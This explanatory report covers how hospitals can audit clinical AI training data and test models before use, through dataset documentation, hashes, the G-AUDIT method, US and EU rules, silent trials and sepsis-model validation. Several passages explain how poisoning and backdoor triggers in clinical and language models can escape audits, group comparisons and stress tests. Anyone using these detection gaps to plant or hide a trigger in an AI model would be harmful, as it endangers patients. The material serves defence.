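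The usual obstacle to checking a commercial product's training data is secrecy. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review of software that looks for possible lung cancers, notes that the training data and code of most commercial algorithms are not public, which limits how well anyone can check them for bias. A vendor may have good privacy reasons for withholding patients' records, but it can still supply patient counts by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and year, along with the exact definition of the label and the share of values it had to fill in.

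Even the developer of a general language model can't say who wrote most of its training text. A hospital can learn more about what its supplier added, such as the tuning examples and the documents in the retrieval store.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a good description of a health dataset contains. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations, known as STANDING Together, and 194 of them voted on the drafts.

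One part is for people who compile datasets. They should explain in plain language why the dataset exists, how patients came to be in it, which groups are missing or scarce, and any known errors and biases. They should also explain how they obtained attributes such as ethnicity, since a patient's own answer may differ from a receptionist's guess. The other part is for people who use the data to build or test AI. They should identify groups at risk of worse care and report how the system performs for each.

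Such a description could have exposed some of the faults discussed in earlier sections. A buyer who read that "need" meant next year's costs would have had reason to question the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Someone who read that the pneumonia records left out treatment after admission might have asked why asthma looked protective.

The recommendations are voluntary and are meant to reveal bias, not tampering. People who compile a dataset can describe only the errors they know about, and they won't know about a chart that a colleague falsified. But one principle in the recommendations, useful in any purchase, is that missing information about a dataset counts as a limitation of the dataset. If a vendor can't say how it determined ethnicity, the hospital should not rely on the vendor's claim that the model works equally well for all ethnic groups.

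### Hashes, signatures and access logs

Provenance is the documented history of where data came from and every change made to it. Written descriptions supply part of that history, and technical records can supply the rest.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single dose from 5 mg to 50 mg produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. If a hospital hashes its training data when it extracts them, it can recalculate the hash a year later to check whether the file has changed. A supplier can also add a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. An access log lists which account opened or changed a file, and when.

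Together, these records can prove that a file has not changed since a particular organisation signed it, but not that its contents were true at that time. Suppose a clerk enters 40 false outcomes on Monday, and the hospital extracts and signs the dataset on Friday. The hash will match, the signature will be genuine, and the log will show an authorised employee doing ordinary work. A signed file of oximeter readings likewise preserves any that overstated the oxygen saturation of a patient with dark skin.

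A digital signature doesn't help either if an attacker alters the file before the vendor signs it. The altered software in the SolarWinds attack carried the company's genuine signature.

The hash of a dataset doesn't prove that the supplier trained the model on that dataset, or only on that dataset. Proving this takes a protected log of the training run, or an independent party who repeats the training. Goh and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for any training process that outsiders can't audit.

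Hashes work well against one attack on language models. If the publisher of a list of web addresses also records a hash of each page, a developer can reject a page whose contents changed after someone bought its lapsed domain. The check would also reject legitimate updates, and it would accept any page that was already false when the hash was recorded.

Technical records are probably most valuable once a hospital suspects a problem. If it learns that one account entered false data, it can use the log to find the entries to remove before retraining. It can also train a model on a version of the dataset from before the suspected change and compare that model's advice with the current model's. Several of the poisoning tests described earlier needed a clean version for comparison, which few hospitals would otherwise have.

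Finding bias still requires someone to compare results between groups of patients, because a complete log of a readable model doesn't guarantee fair advice. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* made this comparison for two models in a simulation, using logs of each step. The simpler model, whose reasoning a person could read, had a statistically significant gender gap in its errors (0.256). The gap in the less transparent model was 0.055, which could be due to chance.

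### How G-AUDIT ranks possible shortcuts

A hospital that has the data can also measure which recorded attributes might serve as shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. An attribute is a risky shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can detect it in the input. G-AUDIT measures both properties before anyone trains the clinical model.

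The first measure, utility, is how much an attribute reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *Y* is the label, such as malignant or benign, and *A* is the attribute. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of the moles in a dataset are malignant. Knowing whether a ruler is present would remove all the uncertainty if rulers appeared beside every malignant mole and no benign one, and none of it if they were equally common beside both. The method adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

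The audit then works as follows:

1. Calculate the utility of every recorded attribute. This needs only the labels and the attributes, not the images.
2. Train a separate network to guess each attribute from the image alone. Divide the images into several parts, train on all but one and guess the attribute for the part left out, until every image has a guess.
3. Measure how much the guesses reveal about the true attribute. This is its detectability.
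4. Plot the two measures against each other, and have experts examine the attributes that score high on both.

A network might guess an attribute by recognising the disease. If older patients have more melanomas, for example, a malignant-looking mole is a clue to age. To avoid this, the method trains separate networks for each diagnosis when the disease affects how the input looks.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with missing attributes.

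| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions ranked highest on both measures. The team had resized all the images to the same dimensions first, yet the networks could still recover most of this information. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size stands in for the type of camera or the clinic. This is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it because the attributes don't include the camera model or its quality. They also don't include whether an image contains a ruler, so someone would have to record that before testing whether rulers are a shortcut in this collection.

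The utilities look small, so the team estimated how much harm they could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how strongly it predicted the diagnosis, and tested the models on images with that link reversed. When the mark's utility matched those of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because it assumes that a model can always detect the mark and that the link reverses completely in new patients.

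Skin colour, in the bottom row of the table, was fairly detectable but unrelated to the diagnosis in these data, so it was not a likely shortcut. A model could still work less well on dark skin. If 2% of the images showed dark skin and the same share of them were malignant as among the rest, the utility of skin colour would be zero, but the model would have few examples of melanoma on dark skin to learn from.

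High scores also need interpretation. Age is a risk factor for skin cancer, so a model may have good reason to use it. Drenkow and colleagues say experts must judge whether an attribute is medically relevant.

The method also works on text and tables. In two of three tasks on doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. An audit limited to demographics would have missed this. In intensive care records for 34,386 patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Joe and colleagues used a pattern of missing values as their backdoor trigger.

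### Whether G-AUDIT could find a rare trigger

G-AUDIT would probably miss a rare trigger, because it can test only recorded attributes and an attacker has no reason to record the trigger. *Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts in images. But the researchers had inserted those artefacts themselves, so they knew which images contained them.

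The second reason is that utility is an average over the whole dataset. Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on 250 of 25,000 skin images and labels all 250 benign, while half of the other images are malignant. The mark predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears, but knowing whether each image has the mark removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, because 99% of the images don't have it. The mark would probably rank low, even though a model could learn it.

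An auditor who knew about the mark could easily find the backdoor by looking only at the marked images, since 250 benign results in a row could not be chance. A hospital could adapt the audit to search small groups of records for labels that are too consistent, but it would have to accept many false alarms from groups that really are alike. Drenkow and colleagues instead merged or dropped some categories with fewer than 100 patients in the intensive care data, so that the networks had enough examples. That step could hide a trigger that appears in only 80 records.

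G-AUDIT requires the training data, so a hospital can run it only on data the hospital holds. For a vendor's product, the hospital can ask the vendor for the G-AUDIT results.

### The end of the US disclosure rule

For a short period, US rules have given hospitals some of this information without having to negotiate for it. ONC (2024), the federal office that oversees the certification of electronic record systems, revised its decision support requirements. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alert. According to a blog commentary, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it.

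The source attributes, also known as model cards, are descriptions that don't give a hospital access to the records or show who could alter them. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule covers only tools supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that buys a separate program from another company may not get these descriptions.

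ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 and did so in October 2026, in a final rule known as HTI-5. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools under the certification programme. ONC had planned to remove 34 of 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept this part of the plan.

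ONC's main reason for proposing to drop the model card requirement was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the cards are really read by the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. The commenters' point answers ONC's main reason, since a purchasing committee can use a card that clinicians don't open, but it doesn't show how many committees did.

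Hospitals will now have to ask for the information themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that hospitals and clinicians objected to taking on this work, and that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Hospitals probably won't get lower prices in return, because ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

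Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital could add the items the federal list lacked, such as who has write access, hashes of each version and notice of any change to the training data. It can also save copies of the existing cards before developers withdraw them.

### The FDA's test of independent review

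The FDA regulates some decision-support software as a medical device, but US law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, it must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally use, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

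For such a review, the FDA says in its guidance that the software or its labelling should describe the intended patients, the inputs, the algorithm's logic and the data behind it, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether those data represent her own patients. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

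The test works reasonably well for a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline. It works much less well for a model trained on records. A pharmacist who reads that a tacrolimus dose is based on recent levels, interacting drugs and 1,262 past patients can't tell from that whether someone falsified the levels. Software that passes the test also avoids FDA review, so no federal reviewer examines its training data either.

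Software that fails the test, or that reads scans, is a device. Unless its type is exempt, the manufacturer has to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. The hospital usually sees only the labelling and a public summary.

### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits a US hospital that receives federal money from discriminating through its use of "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, the hospital has had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

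The duty to look for such tools depends on their inputs, which is a weakness. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only lists of inputs would not have flagged it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a program, but the hospital would have to find the problem another way.

When regulators judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, they consider what information it had from the developer. HTI-5 therefore leaves hospitals with the duty while removing one of the sources they could use to meet it. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA doesn't review many of the tools inside record systems, so the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal protection that applies to them.

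### The EU's rules on data quality and poisoning

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law by regulating training data directly and naming data poisoning. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's approval. Most software that advises on treatment needs this approval.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to manage how they collect, label, clean and update their data, to document where the data came from, and to look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. The maker of a model trained only at one American hospital may therefore need further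 evidence before selling it for patients in rural Spain.

Article 15, which covers accuracy and security, requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components. It doesn't prescribe a method or an acceptable level of risk, so its effect will depend on technical standards and how strictly the approving bodies apply them.

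Hospitals can't rely on these duties yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

Even then, the full technical documentation will go to the approving bodies and authorities. The hospital will receive instructions for use, which must include information about the training data where appropriate, but it will have no general right to inspect the data.

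The Act treats general language models separately. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. The official template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they copied, by amount of content. The list would show a hospital whether a model drew heavily on a known medical site. It would probably not reveal the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because an attacker could put them on a site too small to be listed.

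## Tests before a system may advise on treatment

A hospital can test a system even if the supplier discloses nothing about its training data. Testing usually starts with old records, continues with live patients while staff can't see the output, and ends with cautious use on a ward. Each step can catch some kinds of bad data and miss others. The evidence in this section comes from evaluations of real systems, surveys of hospitals, and worked examples with invented figures. As far as anyone knows, the faults in the real systems were accidental.

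### The developer's held-out data

Vendors normally report how well a model did on records held out from training. A good score shows that the model learned a pattern found throughout the developer's records and didn't just memorise individual patients. If the false records are only in the training data, a bad score can reveal crude poisoning, such as the attack that more than doubled many warfarin doses.

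Testing on held-out data can't reveal a fault that is also in the training data. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk scored well on held-out data, and many poisoned language models score well on benchmarks.

The hospital should also ask how the developer split the data into training and test sets. If the split was by record rather than by patient, the same patient may appear in both sets, and the model can do well by recognising her. A split by hospital is a harder test because the model can't rely on one hospital's equipment or habits.

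### Local records and the Epic Sepsis Model

Next, the hospital can run the system on the records of its own past patients. This can reveal that the developer's patients were too different from the hospital's, or that the model relies on a shortcut that exists only in the developer's records.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of outside tests contradicting a vendor's figures. Epic, the leading US supplier of electronic record systems, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. In 2021, researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that it was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, and was badly calibrated. Other hospitals then tested it too, and a good result at one did not guarantee a good result at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a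 Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range of AUCs in outside tests as 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so she learns little from a score that rises after her order, but it still counts as a successful prediction when the model is tested on old records. Another is that the developer had checked the model against outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

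Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, where about 3% of the patients developed sepsis. The table shows the results for the second version. The last column uses the cut-off that catches 60% of cases at each site.

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
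|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so this time the outside results mostly matched or beat the vendor's. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

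The cut-off scores are a good reason to test even a sound model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The hospital also needs to know how a vendor counts correct predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. If a patient counts as correctly flagged when any score before the onset of sepsis passes the cut-off, 13% of Michigan's flagged patients had sepsis. If each score counts as a separate prediction about the next four hours, only about one alert in 69 was correct.

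Excluding patients can also make the results look better. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of the total.

A local test also depends on the hospital's records being right. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the doctors missed a case, the record shows no sepsis, and a model that misses the same case is marked correct. All four health systems had fine-tuned the second version on their own past patients, which should suit it to local conditions but can also train it to repeat local mistakes.

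### A fault that affects one patient in a hundred

Suppose a model gives the right advice to 90% of patients, and bad training data then reduce its accuracy to 40% for one patient in every hundred, such as people with a rare gene variant. Its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point:

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 40% = 89.5%

A hospital that tests the model on 2,000 patients would expect 1,790 correct answers instead of 1,800. That difference is 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points (a measure of how much such a result varies by chance), so nobody would notice it. The hospital would need about 29,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and even then it might attribute the drop to a slightly different mix of patients.

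About 20 of the 2,000 patients have the variant. At 90% accuracy, the model would be right for 18 of them, but it is right for only eight. The chance of so few correct answers at that accuracy is less than one in ten million. Checking these patients separately would reveal the fault.

It is hard to know which 20 patients to check. The hospital can start by grouping patients by age, sex and ethnicity, but bad data may be confined to one ward, laboratory, scanner or referring clinic, or to patients with a missing measurement. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If the model is 90% accurate for every group, and the hospital checks 200 groups of 20 patients, about nine groups would have 15 or fewer correct answers by chance. The hospital can test new patients from the suspicious groups, since a real fault should appear again.

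This kind of check also needs a trustworthy record of the right answer. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those expected from different rates of sepsis. But their definition of sepsis depended on what doctors ordered. If doctors ordered fewer cultures for one group, some of the cases the model missed in that group would count as correct predictions.

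A backdoor can go undetected in every comparison between groups. If no test patient carries the trigger, the backdoor causes no extra errors. If one patient in 10,000 carries it, a test on 2,000 patients has an 82% chance of including none. If the test did include one, the backdoor would add a single error to about 200 ordinary ones.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the hospital edits or invents records to see how the model responds to situations its test patients may not cover. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires such tests before a system influences care, using inputs such as scans badly distorted by metal implants or anatomy unlike any in the training data.

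A dosing system allows more specific tests, because pharmacists often know whether a dose should go up or down. These are some possible tests, each of which changes one thing in a patient's record.

| Change | Sound response | What a different response might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worsen the kidney function of a patient on a drug that the kidneys remove | The dose falls or stays the same | The model learned from false doses or from confounded records |
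| Change only the patient's race or income | The dose stays the same unless there is a medical reason | The model learned a biased habit |
| Delete a routine measurement | The dose changes little, or the software asks for the value | The model uses missing data as a shortcut or a trigger |
| Add an irrelevant sentence to the notes | The dose stays the same | The model responds to a textual shortcut or trigger |

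Testers could have exposed the pneumonia model's flaw by adding asthma to a patient's record, which would have lowered the predicted risk of death. They can also put a false recommendation in a discharge note and check whether the system accepts it, as language models have done in experiments.

Stress tests find only the faults that someone thinks to test for. The trigger for a backdoor could be any three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, and a hospital that tried a million a day would need more than 2,700 years to try them all. The hospital is more likely to find the kinds of trigger that researchers have already described, such as nonsense strings and unusual patterns of missing values.

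Goh and colleagues recommend that language models undergo independent tests for backdoors and harder tests of clinical reasoning. They argue that a poisoned model may answer a simple question correctly but is far more likely to show flawed logic when writing a multi-step treatment plan. This is their opinion rather than an experimental result, and it probably holds for only some attacks, since a model can reason correctly from a false claim about one drug.

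The suggestion to test the system on cases typical of the department is more practical. If the system will advise on anticoagulants, for example, pharmacists can write cases for every anticoagulant the hospital stocks, including cases of patients who have kidney disease or take interacting drugs.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, the system processes data from live patients, but the staff who treat them can't see its output. The hospital can run one as follows:

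1. Fix the version of the model and the cut-off score, and decide in advance which results would be good enough.
2. Connect the model to the data it would receive in normal use, including late results and gaps.
3. Store each output where the treating staff can't see it.
4. Treat the patients as usual.
5. Compare the outputs with what happened, for all patients and for each group.
6. Correct any faults and repeat the trial on new patients.

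The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto tested a model this way for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model estimated from ultrasound images whether a kidney was obstructed. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation. They hoped the model would spare children invasive tests and speed up surgery for those who needed it.

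The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new images of 523 kidneys while the clinic treated the children as usual. The AUC dropped to 0.50. The model classed every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The team first suspected that differences between the patients explained the model's poor performance. The new children were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and the mix of left and right kidneys was different. But giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

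The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs. Running both through the same preparation steps didn't help. When the team also saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. The original model must have depended on some effect of how the files were saved. Testing on the held-out images could not reveal this because they came from the same collection as the training images.

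The team then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, with images of 711 kidneys from 202 children. The version that used age and side had an AUC of 0.91. It caught 97% of the 75 obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the 636 others. It flagged about 73 obstructed kidneys and 293 unobstructed ones, so about one warning in five was correct. This model could help a clinic rule out obstruction, but it would be a poor basis for deciding to operate.

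Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal area. They concluded that the model was safe for every group because it caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in each. But the girls in the second trial had only six obstructed kidneys between them, and catching all six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. One postal area had no obstructed kidneys, so the trial could not measure how many the model would miss there. Kwong and colleagues also state that the model correctly cleared more than half of the healthy kidneys in every group, although their figure for left-sided swelling is 48%.

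A silent trial can catch changes in equipment, file formats and patients since the training data were collected. Like a split by date, it can also expose falsification that stopped before the trial began, but not errors or bad habits that persist. In Toronto, the model was scored against the surgeons' decision to operate, so a model that copied their mistakes would have scored well. A silent trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 500 patients has a 61% chance of including none of them.

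Treatment advice is harder to test silently than a prediction because, as with old records, nobody sees what would have happened if the doctor had followed the advice. The tacrolimus model from San Diego partly avoids this problem, since a hospital could enter the dose the doctor gave and compare the predicted blood level with the laboratory result. For a system that recommends vasopressors in sepsis, the hospital can only list the cases where the system and the doctor disagreed and ask specialists to review them.

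Little published evidence shows how well hospitals run silent trials. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development, including silent trials, and found 18 that met their criteria. Direct evidence from systems in live use came mainly from radiology and wealthy countries. The review covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so it would have missed silent trials that hospitals ran but never published.

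### A limited introduction

Once a system has passed its silent trial, the hospital can introduce it on a small scale. Goh and colleagues recommend first working out what data the system can access, what actions it can take and how it might fail, then starting with clearly bounded tasks. For example, a hospital could begin with one drug on one ward and have a pharmacist approve every dose.

This is the first test that measures what happens to patients when doctors follow the advice, so it is the first that could directly expose confounding by indication. But it can reliably detect harm only if the effect is large or the trial is long. In the earlier example of two doses, a model that recommended the low dose for everyone raised deaths from 215 to 248 per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, a hospital would need about 2,600 patients treated with the system's advice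 and the same number treated without it. The extra harm from undertreatment would be easiest to see among severely ill patients, whose death rate rose from 42.5% to 50%. About 690 of them in each group would be enough, but that is still more than one ward is likely to treat in a few months.

A hospital can find a dosing error much more easily when it shows in a blood test, as with tacrolimus, and can stop using the system before many patients have received the wrong dose.

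Once staff can see the advice, it can also distort the records that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with a mild fever. If the patient also shows signs of organ damage from another illness, those orders may make her meet the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm counts as a correct one. Wong and colleagues checked for this because their hospitals were already using the second version's alerts. They found no significant difference in sepsis rates before and after that version was introduced, which suggests that the distortion was small.

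The preferred test was to run both versions of the sepsis alert system silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not switch them off. After changing to the new version, the hospitals kept the old one running in the background for comparison. Any hospital that replaces a system can do the same, and check the patients for whom the two versions suddenly disagree.

### Who gives permission

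The Hospital for Sick Children takes models through three stages: development, a silent trial and a clinical evaluation in which the model may influence care. For the kidney model, clinical experts set a target of catching 90% of obstructed kidneys because missing one would be especially harmful. Clinicians, nurse practitioners, trainees, computer scientists, web developers and patient representatives judged whether the software was practical. An untrained user could get a prediction in less than a minute. The team also surveyed families, who knew little about how the model would be used in their child's care. The version that failed the first silent trial did not advance to the clinical stage.

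In England, the managers of a hospital trust may have to approve even a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that ran without showing its results to clinicians. The trusts' governance teams approved it as an evaluation of an existing service because it could not affect care. The results then went into a safety case, a document that sets out the risks of new software and how the organisation will control them.

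For language models, Goh and colleagues propose dividing the work between IT security staff and a clinical governance committee. The security staff would check the supplier's account of the data and the model, as well as the tests for backdoors. The committee would oversee tests of the model's medical performance. If a model passes the early tests but fails a late one, Goh and colleagues recommend investigating it rather than simply rejecting it, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

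Few US hospitals seem to divide responsibility this way. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports who was responsible for evaluating predictive AI at hospitals that used it. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% department leaders and 56% a committee for clinical decision support. Only 41% named IT staff, the lowest figure of any group listed. A committee of doctors may judge a dose well but is less likely to know how to check a model for tampering.

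### How many hospitals test their models

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 annual survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis of the results by Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

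These figures appear to include only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. Using the same survey, Chang and colleagues separated those hospitals from ones that had tested only some.

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
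| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The change therefore came mainly from hospitals that already did some testing and began to test more of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same rates for all or most models.

Few hospitals said they did no testing at all. Most hospitals that didn't report testing in 2024 didn't know whether anyone had tested their models. This was the case for 15% of hospitals when asked about accuracy and 21% when asked about bias. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024, which makes it hard for those hospitals to ask the developer about training data.

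The survey probably makes the testing look better than it is. The respondents, usually chief information officers, described their own hospitals, and only about half of hospitals replied in 2024, although the researchers adjusted for this. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated on its own data or its health system's, so a quick check on 100 old records and a six-month silent trial would both count.

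The questions about testing also covered only predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey reported using generative AI, which includes language models. It also found that 41% of hospitals used AI to recommend treatments. In the previous surveys, recommending treatments meant finding similar patients and looking at their outcomes, which is particularly prone to confounding by indication.

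Hospitals with less money and fewer specialists test less. Chang and colleagues found that local tests for accuracy and bias were more common at larger hospitals, urban ones and those that belonged to a health system. McDill reports that hospitals that developed their own models were also more likely to test them than hospitals that bought models. Nong warns that rural and other poorly funded hospitals often buy models designed for patients very different from their own. These hospitals have the most to learn from a local test, but a small hospital may need years to treat enough patients for one. With 200 suitable patients a year, it would take ten years to reach the 2,000 in the earlier example, and only two patients a year would belong to the affected group. Several small hospitals that use the same model could find the fault much sooner by sharing their results.

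## Checks on each dose and monitoring after introduction

Even a system that has passed its tests will sometimes recommend a wrong dose. Hospitals have several older safeguards, introduced to catch human mistakes, that check a dose before it reaches the patient. These have been studied using simulated orders and records of ordinary care, not doses recommended by a poisoned or biased model. There is less evidence on monitoring AI after its introduction, and most of what has been published consists of proposals.

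### One dose on its way to the patient

Suppose a hospital allows between 500 and 2,000 mg a day of an intravenous antibiotic that the kidneys remove. A model recommends a dose for a patient who needs 750 mg a day because their kidneys work poorly.

When the doctor enters the order, the record system compares it with a drug database, which hospitals usually buy from a specialist company. The software can check the dose against a range, look for interactions with the patient's other drugs, and account for her age, diagnoses and kidney function. The database's rules don't come from the model's training data, so false training records don't affect them.

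US hospitals can test such checks by entering unsafe orders for invented patients into their own record systems and noting which orders trigger a warning. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 358 hospitals that used the same drug database. The table shows the averages for 2018.

| Problem with the order | Orders that triggered a warning |
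|---|---|
| Allergy | 97% |
| Excessive daily dose | 80% |
| Interaction with another drug | 78% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 36% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 22% |

Potentially fatal orders triggered a warning 81% of the time. With every warning switched on, the database scored 94% overall in a single test, but the hospitals using it averaged 66% and ranged from 24% to 100%. Some of the researchers work for the database's vendor, which has an interest in blaming the hospitals' settings. Still, the wide range among hospitals using the same product suggests that settings matter a great deal.

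That study left out kidney checks. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) included them among the advanced checks, along with checks for age, diagnosis and daily dose. In 2018, the advanced checks caught 46% of unsafe orders, compared with 86% for the basic ones.

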